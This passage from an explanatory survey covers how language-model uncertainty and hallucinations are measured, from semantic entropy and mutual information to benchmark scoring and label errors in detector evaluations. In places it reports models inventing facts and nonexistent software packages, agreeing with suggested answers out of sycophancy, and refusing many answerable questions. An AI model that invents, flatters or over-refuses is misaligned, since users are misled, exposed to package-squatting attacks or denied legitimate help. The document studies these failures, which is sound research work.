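|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the reply | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 scores did worse when a question had several right answers. If N answers are equally good and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each gets 1/N, which is a negative log-probability of ln N. With eight desert animals to choose from, each answer scores ln 8, or 2.08 nats, even if the model knows all eight. Scores based on agreement rise for the same reason.

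Incomplete questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong.

One way to find where the uncertainty comes from is to add the missing detail to the question and sample again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarification greatly reduced uncertainty on questions that a second model had diagnosed as ambiguous, but had little effect when knowledge was missing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that information about ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty, although its method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity.

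Programming is an extreme case, because a working program can take many forms. Kadavath and colleagues gave this as the reason entropy became less informative on such tasks as models grew. They saw the same decline with a second measure, for which they put 30 samples into one prompt and computed how well the model predicted the combined text.

Some of the variety may have come from failed programs, though. A problem counted as solved if ten attempts had a better than even chance of including a working program, which is possible when only about 7% of a model's programs work. Grouping programs by their output on the same test inputs would distinguish those that behave differently from those that differ only in their code.

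### Showing the model a possible answer

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, propose a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without an answer key. The experimenter samples an answer from the model, adds it to the prompt as one possible answer, and asks the question again. The added answer should shift the model's distribution over answers if the model lacks the fact, but not if the question has many right answers and this is one of them.

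Two well-informed people who are asked separately where Wendlake was born will name the same town, so anyone who doesn't know the answer should copy the first reply they hear. If the two are asked to name a place near the Welsh border, they choose independently, and the first reply doesn't help predict the second.

Mutual information measures how much the first answer changes the second. The formula is Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], where p(a, b) is the probability of getting answer a and then answer b. Mutual information is zero if the first answer makes no difference to the second.

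Suppose a model gives Hereford and Ludlow a probability of 0.5 each, and putting either town in the prompt raises that town's probability to 0.9. Each matching pair then has probability 0.45 and each mismatched pair 0.05. The mutual information is 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.25), or 0.37 nats. The table compares this model with four others, using illustrative numbers.

| Situation | Before | After seeing one answer | Entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
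|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, fact missing | Hereford 0.5, Ludlow 0.5 | Town shown rises to 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Any place near the border | Hereford 0.5, Ludlow 0.5 | No change | 0.69 | 0 |
| Birthplace, fact known | Ludlow 0.95, Hereford 0.05 | No change | 0.20 | 0 |
| Birthplace, firm false belief | Hereford 0.95, Ludlow 0.05 | No change | 0.20 | 0 |
| Any place near the border, avoids repetition | Hereford 0.5, Ludlow 0.5 | Town shown falls to 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

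Mutual information, unlike entropy, can distinguish the missing birthplace from the open-ended question. But it misses a firm false belief, because the model's answer doesn't change. It also gives a false alarm if a model avoids repeating the answer it was shown, so the experimenter should check whether the probability of that answer rose or fell. A model that tends to agree with its users could also cause a false alarm by accepting a suggested town even though it has stored the right one.

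*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) obtains a formal guarantee by training a model on pairs of answers to the same question, so that it learns to predict one answer when shown the other. If its predictions for pairs are calibrated, the model relies on the answer it is shown only when it lacks knowledge, and how much it relies on that answer shows how far its own probabilities may be from the true ones.

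Let p be the share of well-informed people who would answer "Ludlow". A calibrated model that is uncertain about p gives one "Ludlow" a probability equal to the average of p over its possible values, and two in a row the average of p². Subtracting the square of the first number from the second gives the variance of p, which measures the model's ignorance. The variance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 if p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 if p is certainly 0.5. The guarantee requires enough paired answers for training, and it does not cover an ordinary chatbot that receives a suggested answer in its prompt.

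Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried a similar test on single tokens. In their example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, "Sweden", while "Vänern is" has many.

The first experiment trained a small model on an artificial task. It learned to answer coded questions whose first digit showed whether the answer was fixed or chosen at random each time. When the prompt contained only the question, the model gave the two possible answers about equal probability on both types of question. When the prompt also included an answer, the model copied it on fixed-answer questions, whether or not it was right, and ignored it on the others. A language model can therefore learn to tell questions with fixed answers from questions with random ones, at least when one digit marks the difference.

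For real text, they built a prompt for each of the small model's most probable next tokens. Each prompt contained the text, that token, a marker for the start of a new document, and then the text again. The score was the small model's lowest entropy across these prompts. They labelled the uncertainty epistemic if a larger model was sure of the next token.

With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the test had an AUROC of 0.68–0.71, compared with 0.52–0.56 for the model's original entropy. The test needed the document marker and failed on Pythia, another family of models. A probe on LLaMA 7B's activations did much better, with an AUROC of 0.93–0.94 on Wikipedia text and 0.79–0.88 on code and other unfamiliar text. These tests left out borderline tokens, and including them lowered the probe's accuracy from about 85% to 75%.

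The labels are a more serious problem for detecting absent knowledge. If neither model has stored Wendlake's birthplace, both are uncertain, and the method labels the uncertainty as aleatoric even though the question has one right answer. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this error. The error probably affects rare facts most, since the larger model is most likely to lack those.

### Training a model to list its alternatives

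Another approach is to have the model state several answers at once. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model favour one dominant answer and suppress plausible alternatives. They trained Qwen3 8B to reason once and then list several different answers, and rewarded it for each correct one.

In a second version, the model also gives a confidence for each answer. The reward falls by the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). For an answer that is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.4 and 0.49 at a confidence of 0.9, so the reward is highest when the confidence matches the chance of being right. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30 for a patient with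 a fever who is coughing up blood.

Giving each answer its own confidence could help distinguish ignorance from a question with many right answers. A model that does not know where Wendlake was born might list three towns at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while a model naming three places near the border could give each 0.95. Before training, the researchers set a rule that kept the confidences from adding up to more than 1 on questions with one right answer, so the experiments do not show that a model can make this distinction for itself.

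The results were mixed. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the first program listed was correct 49% of the time, compared with 29% for a model trained to give one answer, and listing programs took less than half as many tokens as repeated sampling. On medical cases, the measure of correct diagnoses per set rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. On questions with supporting passages removed, the lists included more correct answers, but the first answer was no more accurate. These figures are for the version without confidences, and adding confidences made little difference to the accuracy of the first answer.

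### Rare facts and familiar names

A detector trained on correct and invented answers may learn to recognise familiar subjects instead of true statements. It would then flag a correct answer about an obscure person as invented.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, looked for signs of familiarity in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked the models to identify 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones, and measured how concentrated a layer's activity was at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Each neuron's share of the activity is its squared activation divided by the total of the squared activations in the layer. One measure of concentration is the entropy of these shares, and another is the sum of their squares.

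The better of the two measures separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.97–1.00. It separated obscure real names from invented ones less well, at 0.70–0.82, and the spelling of the invented names may account for some of this separation. The activity therefore mainly indicates whether a name is familiar, not whether the person exists.

Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy. The smallest model recognised the famous names almost as well as the largest, but under strict grading it answered correctly in all five samples for none of the 42, compared with 19 for the largest. Methods for separating right answers about famous athletes from wrong ones gave inconsistent results. The best figure that looked reliable was 0.93, for a probe on the largest model, but the smaller group in that comparison had only nine athletes.

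Semantic entropy did not solve the problem either, because in all four models it was higher on average for obscure real athletes than for invented ones. Ranking answers by entropy would therefore make the real athletes look slightly more suspicious. Brzezinka did not grade the answers about obscure athletes, so the study doesn't show how many correct answers a detector would reject.

There may have been few correct answers to reject. When Cheang and colleagues grouped people by Wikipedia page views, Llama 3 8B answered correctly for only 5% of people in the least-viewed group, compared with 52% in the most-viewed. A detector that flagged every name in the least-viewed group would be right 95% of the time, but it would reject every correct answer.

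Two benchmarks seem to disagree about whether invented subjects can stand in for rare ones. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created more than 60,000 non-existent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only those with no exact match in a body of text with over 2.3 trillion tokens. Any description of such a concept counts as an invention, which makes the answers easy to grade. (A real concept missing from that text would be misclassified, along with any correct answer about it.)

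Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models abstained on non-existent, rare and common concepts, using four types of question and two sets of concepts. Rare concepts had at most 15 matches in the text and common ones at least 500. Across the 64 combinations, abstention on non-existent concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare ones, but only at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. They conclude that non-existent concepts are a useful proxy for rare ones.

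*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models about invented artworks and research papers and about obscure real ones, using the same question templates for both. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. The proposed explanation is that an invented item has no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one has left a few traces, which make models more likely to guess because a guess has some chance of being right.

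The two findings are compatible. Models that abstain more on one group can also abstain more on the other, even if they all abstain much less on one of the groups. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of invented items, and on 50%, 30% and 10% of rare ones. The correlation is perfect, but every model abstains 40 percentage points less on the rare items. Invented items can therefore help rank models by caution, but may greatly overstate how often a model will abstain on obscure real subjects. The two studies also used different models and kinds of items.

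The wording of the question also matters. Six models said non-existent concepts were real 16% of the time when asked whether the concepts existed, but gave meanings for them 33% of the time when asked what they meant. Asking first whether Wendlake existed could expose an invented clockmaker, but it could also lead the model to deny that a real one existed.

Neither benchmark directly tests whether a detector can recognise a correct but unusual answer. A better test would use only obscure subjects with verified facts and compare the detector's scores for a model's right and wrong answers about them. A detector that measures only familiarity would then do little better than chance.

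### Right answers that contradict common opinion

Suppose most web pages have copied a mistake and give Wendlake's birthplace as Hereford, but the parish register records Ludlow. If a model samples Hereford nine times and Ludlow once, any score based on agreement among the samples rates the correct answer below the error.

Better detectors can reduce such mistakes but cannot eliminate them. Suppose two worlds differ only in a parish register that no training text mentions, which records Ludlow in the first world and Hereford in the second. Identical training produces the same model in both, with the same parameters, activations and response distribution. Any detector that examines only the model must therefore give "Ludlow" the same score in both worlds, although the answer is true only in the first.

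A detector can still estimate how often answers with a particular score are right, but the estimate depends on how common inventions are among the answers tested. Suppose a model produces 900 inventions and 100 correct unusual answers, and a detector flags 80% of the inventions and 20% of the correct answers.

| Answer | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 720 | 180 | 900 |
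| Correct but unusual | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 answers that pass (31%) are correct, up from the original 10%. The detector's AUROC of 0.80 is about the same as the average that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy in 2024, so it isn't unusually weak.

Before the detector runs, the odds that an answer is correct are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Correct answers are four times as likely to pass as inventions (80% against 20%), so the odds for an answer that passes are 4 to 9, a 31% chance of being correct. For 90% of the passing answers to be correct, the detector would have to flag about 99% of the inventions while still passing 80% of the correct answers.

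The share of passing answers that are correct depends on how many answers were correct before the detector was applied. In Cheang and colleagues' test, 52% of answers about the most-viewed people were correct, compared with 5% for the least-viewed. With the same detector, about 81% of the answers that pass would be correct for the most-viewed people, and 17% for the least-viewed.

These calculations may also overstate how well the detector works, because they assume that it flags only 20% of correct unusual answers. A detector that responds to familiarity could flag many more. If it flagged 60% in the original example, only 40 correct answers would pass alongside the 180 inventions, so 18% of the passing answers would be correct.

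### What outside checks add

Looking up a source, running a program or checking a proof provides evidence that the model's response distribution doesn't contain.

Fan and colleagues required models to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then searched the web, retrieved the full text where possible, and checked whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim. The second check found more failures when models could search the web. On research questions, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a web search tool cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the cited source. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning on and web search, 6.4% of references were faulty and 51.6% of claims lacked support.

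The judge also makes errors. In a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported the claim. If it was right about 88% of both correct and wrong answers, applying it to the 260 answers above would leave about 70 correct ones and 22 inventions. That would raise the share of correct answers from 31% to 76%, a much larger gain than the first detector's, though checking sources takes more work.

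A source can support a false answer. If the judge found only the pages that copied the mistake, it would accept Hereford and reject Ludlow. Failing to find a source is also weak evidence against an obscure fact, because many parish records are not online.

Running code avoids this dependence on what other people wrote. A correct program passes its tests whether the model writes it in every sample or once in a thousand. If the 1,000 answers above were programs with a complete set of tests, an experimenter could run them all and keep the 100 that work, without a detector. But real tests cover only some inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 90% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests.

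Code can also check some surprising factual claims. A group needs only 23 members before two of them probably share a birthday, though many people guess well over 100. A short calculation gives a probability of 50.7% for 23 people, assuming that birthdays are spread evenly over 365 days.

A formal proof can establish a result for every case. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, however unusual the conclusion. If a model produced 999 failed proofs and one valid one, the checker would accept only the valid one. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that the statement is false. Programs and proofs also can't establish a historical fact, such as where a clockmaker was born, without a reliable record.

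## How do benchmarks count abstentions and inventions, and how often do they mislabel them?

Benchmarks that let a model abstain usually grade each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. The table shows six measures that researchers compute from such counts. The last two come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

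| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right ÷ all questions | 60% |
| Error rate | Wrong ÷ all questions | 20% |
| Coverage | Answered ÷ all questions | 80% |
| Selective risk | Wrong ÷ answered | 25% |
| "Hallucination rate" | Wrong ÷ all questions the model did not get right | 50% |
| Net score | Percentage right minus percentage wrong | 40 |

Other benchmarks use "hallucination rate" to mean the error rate or the selective risk, so different benchmarks could report this model's hallucination rate as 20%, 25% or 50%.

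The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If the model learned the answers to 10 of the questions it had abstained on, it would have 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 abstentions. Its selective risk would fall from 25% to 22%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 67%, because the same 20 errors would be divided by 30 errors and abstentions instead of 40.

Because the net score subtracts 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, let this threshold vary. With a threshold of τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention scores 0. At τ = 0.5, the model in the table averages 0.20 points per question. At τ = 0.85, it averages (60 × 0.15 − 20 × 0.85)/100 = −0.08, so it would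 score higher by abstaining every time.

They used this score to test a separate model trained to select which answers from Qwen3 14B to release. Compared with a filter based on Qwen's own estimate of whether its answer was true, the trained selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, the selector still scored worse than a system that always abstains.

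### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure both recall and abstention. According to Artificial Analysis' page on the benchmark, the original version has 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

The scores depend on the version of the test. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, and attributed a slight rise in scores to more robust grading. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. One of its grades is for partial answers, which count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator.

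Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test first appeared, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. On version 1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54 at its high effort setting (effort controls how much a model reasons before answering). Its hallucination rate was 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and just under 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 37%.

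Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. It must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, which leaves about 10% for partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate works out at about 69%. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon did, but it also invented far more answers. For OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort in November 2026.

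Published hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon include 4.2% and 11%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites version 1.1 as updated on November 7 but does not give an effort setting. Artificial Analysis ranks each setting separately, and the two lowest rates in its earlier ranking were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Carbon, both at high effort. That ranking had no Carbon setting at 4.2%, so the figure may come from a setting added later, or it may be Argon's rate under the wrong name. Dividing Carbon's wrong answers by all questions gives 4.3–4.8% after allowing for rounding, which is close to 4.2% but does not match it. The 11% figure is safer to quote because its setting is known.

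In either case, the article's summary misstates the rate by saying that a model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". A model that got 90% of the questions right and 5% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 50%.

Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing. This description fits guesses better than false beliefs. A model that has learned the wrong birthplace for Tobias Wendlake may have no internal sign of ignorance, but its error counts the same as naming a town at random. Two models with the same rate could therefore need different remedies.

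A high score could also come from training on the test questions. Models that had memorised the public questions should score higher on them than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis compared net scores on the two sets for 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991, with scores on the public questions averaging 0.2 points lower.

### Refusing answerable questions, and answering impossible ones

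A model can keep its error rate low by refusing many questions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports false refusals, which are refusals of answerable questions. On one of its tasks, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers but refused 56.77% of the answerable questions (cited in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

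"Falsely" is a strong word here, since refusing is right if the model never learned the answer. Rerunning the refused questions and forcing the model to answer, as in the Refusal Index, would show how many it refused despite knowing the answer.

A benchmark that scored replies by user satisfaction could reward invention over abstention. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people a mix of correct answers, hallucinations and refusals. The participants were more satisfied with the hallucinations than with the refusals, although they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers.

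Even frontier models struggled to abstain on AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) applied the idea to programming. They wrote 270 requests that no code can satisfy, such as using a software package that does not exist or counting distinct items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. To catch models that refuse everything, they included another 91 requests that were nearly identical but solvable. They gave both sets to 17 open-weight models with 7 to 671 billion parameters.

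The models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. Only one of the 1,547 replies to solvable requests was a refusal, so the models were not avoiding inventions by refusing too much.

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, with the hallucination rate falling from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. For plausible but non-existent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The difference makes sense because a textbook may explain why an algorithm is impossible, but no text lists the packages that nobody has published. If a package's name is absent from a model's training data, the package may not exist, or the data may simply not include it. These errors create a security risk, since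 an attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent.

Reasoning models did not reliably hallucinate less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size. But MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest rate at 23%, is also a reasoning model.

The results depend partly on how Dasu and colleagues distinguished abstentions from inventions. If a reply warned that a package might not exist but then wrote code for it anyway, they counted it as a hallucination. Such replies made up 19% of all hallucinations. Counting them as abstentions would have lowered the overall hallucination rate from 54% to about 44%.

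MiniMax-M3 used its whole output allowance on reasoning in 28 of its 361 replies and never gave an answer. The language model that judged the replies often labelled these empty replies as refusals, apparently because its instructions included the reason the request was impossible. Dasu and colleagues overrode these labels and counted the empty replies as failures, which added about five percentage points to MiniMax-M3's hallucination rate. With a much larger allowance, 23 of the 28 replies finished.

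On 138 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge agreed with them 94% of the time about the outcome. It agreed only 67% of the time about how a model had hallucinated, for example whether it had included a warning. The figure of 19% is therefore rough. (The researchers had re-examined every disagreement before settling their own labels, which may have raised the agreement.)

### When the reference answer is incomplete or wrong

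Most factual benchmarks compare a reply with a reference answer. The simplest method is to require an exact match, usually after removing differences in capitals and punctuation. This mislabels a correct answer that is missing from the list of accepted ones. For example, if the list for Wendlake's county contains only "Shropshire", a model that replies "Salop", an old name for the same county, is marked wrong.

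Such mistakes can change the conclusion of a test. Suppose a system answers only when fairly sure, and 90% of its answers are right. With Terven and colleagues' threshold of 0.85, it earns 0.05 points per answer. If exact matching rejects one in nine of the right answers, the measured accuracy drops to 80% and the score to −0.05, so a useful system appears worse than one that never answers. Terven and colleagues had people review a sample of the automatic grades, and the improvement on TriviaQA remained.

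A benchmark's reference answers can be wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a SimpleQA test in which the AI summaries in Google's search results were right 91% of the time with Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information, and researchers at the company have released a corrected subset, *SimpleQA Verified*. Such errors can easily arise. In one disputed item, the summary gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, while the accepted answer was 1986, and one of the summary's sources was a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

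Wrong reference answers matter most for the best models. Suppose 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, and a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and abstains on the other 100. About 27 of its correct answers will be marked as errors. Its measured accuracy is 87%, close to the real 90%. But although it invented nothing, its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is 27/127, or 21%.

### Word overlap, entailment and judging models

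Research on detectors needs a label for every reply, and these labels usually come from reference answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that the labels can measure either faithfulness to the reference or factual correctness. Under faithfulness, any claim that the reference does not support counts as a hallucination. Under factual correctness, a claim counts only if it contradicts the reference or is specific and false.

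Judging a reply by factual correctness or by faithfulness to the reference usually gives the same result. If the reference gives Wendlake's birthplace as "Ludlow", the reply "Ludlow" passes both criteria and "Hereford" fails both. "Ludlow, in 1731" also fails both if the year is wrong. But if Wendlake was born in 1731, that reply is factually correct and still unfaithful to the reference, which gives no year.

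Valjakka and colleagues gave each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). A human annotator labelled all 900 replies for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the reference answer was not enough.

A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the replies, and the agreement between the two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81. Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

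They then compared the first annotator's labels with several automatic ones:

- ROUGE-L measures word overlap, based on the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order. A reply with too little overlap counts as a hallucination.
- An entailment model judges whether the reference implies the reply.
- A language model judges the reply, with instructions that ask either about faithfulness or about factual correctness.

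The table shows results for some of these, each given as a range across the three models that wrote the replies. The percentages are calculated from the published error counts.

| Source of the labels | Kappa with human labels | Correct replies labelled as hallucinations | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.35–0.47 | 8–15% | 40–53% |
| Entailment by the reference | 0.03–0.05 | 93–94% | 1–3% |
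| GPT-5.4, asked about faithfulness | 0.02–0.31 | 66–98% | 0–3% |
| GPT-5.4, asked about correctness | 0.62–0.78 | 9–27% | 10–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about faithfulness | 0.69–0.74 | 16–19% | 8–12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about correctness | 0.71–0.76 | 7–16% | 13–18% |

The entailment labels rejected nearly every correct reply. GPT-5.4 rejected almost as many when instructed to judge faithfulness, but changing the instructions removed most of these errors. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the change. Using a more capable judge therefore doesn't guarantee good labels, because two strong models can apply the same instruction very differently.

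Two further tests support this explanation. Because the correctness instructions were longer and more structured, Valjakka and colleagues also tried structured faithfulness instructions and terse correctness instructions, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The criterion, not the structure, made the difference. They also removed the extra material from replies before judging them for faithfulness, which cut the share of correct replies labelled as hallucinations from 52.9% to 23.2%.

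Word overlap probably performs worse in practice than the table suggests, because the researchers tuned its threshold on human labels. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, while the detector papers they reviewed used 0.3 or 0.5. Thresholds that high can mislabel correct replies written as full sentences. For example, if the reference is "Ludlow" and the reply is "Tobias Wendlake was born in Ludlow", one of the reply's six words matches. The precision (P) is 1/6 and the recall (R) is 1, so ROUGE-L, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), is 0.29. A threshold of 0.3 would label this correct reply as a hallucination.

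A wrong answer can also score highly on overlap. If the reference is "born in Ludlow" and the reply is "born in Hereford", two of three words match and the score is 0.67, well above either threshold. The higher thresholds may have suited the earlier papers if their models gave shorter replies, but a threshold chosen for one style of answer can work badly for another.

The human labels are imperfect too. The two people disagreed on some replies (kappa 0.81), and the main comparison relied on a single annotator. The best judges agreed with that annotator nearly as closely (up to 0.78) as the two people agreed with each other. All the replies also came from small models answering short questions in English.

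These findings affect how to read earlier detector results. When Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on short questions, GPT-4 judged only whether a reply meant the same as the expected answer, so Valjakka and colleagues class the resulting labels as faithfulness labels. For the biographies, people checked each claim. The average AUROC of 0.790 on short questions therefore measures how well semantic entropy predicted a mismatch with the reference answer, which is close to, but not the same as, an error.

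### How labels can favor the wrong detector

If labelling mistakes are random, they pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but on average do not change the detectors' ranking. Mistakes that occur mostly in one kind of reply are worse, because a detector can score well by recognising that kind of reply.

Suppose a model gives 100 replies. Fifty are correct and worded like the reference, 30 are correct but worded unusually, and 20 are wrong, including 10 that are worded unusually. One detector flags every unusually worded reply, whether or not it is correct. Another flags 80% of wrong replies and 20% of correct ones, regardless of wording. The table shows each detector's AUROC with accurate labels and with labels that mark every unusually worded reply as wrong.

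| Detector | Accurate labels | Labels that reject unusual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Flags unusual wording | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Flags errors | 0.80 | 0.62 |

With the bad labels, 50 replies count as hallucinations, and the wording detector catches 40 of them with no false alarms. The error detector flags only 6 of the 30 correct replies in unusual wording, and the other 24 count as misses because they are labeled as hallucinations. A researcher who trusted these labels would discard the error detector, even though it is the better one.

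The example is extreme, but real detectors could benefit in the same way. "Salop" is a less common word than "Shropshire", so a perplexity detector would tend to flag it, and exact-match labelling would count the flag as correct. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to flag uncommon words directly. Correct but unusual answers would then count as inventions in both the training data and the test.

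Valjakka and colleagues, who did not rank detectors themselves, cite *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025) among the evidence that automatic metrics that match human judgments poorly can overstate progress or rank methods wrongly. They advise stating which criterion the labels follow, telling judging models that a detail missing from the reference is not necessarily false, and checking the labels against a small set of human labels before using them to compare detectors. For absent knowledge, that set should include correct answers in unusual wording, because an average over ordinary answers could hide the errors that matter most.
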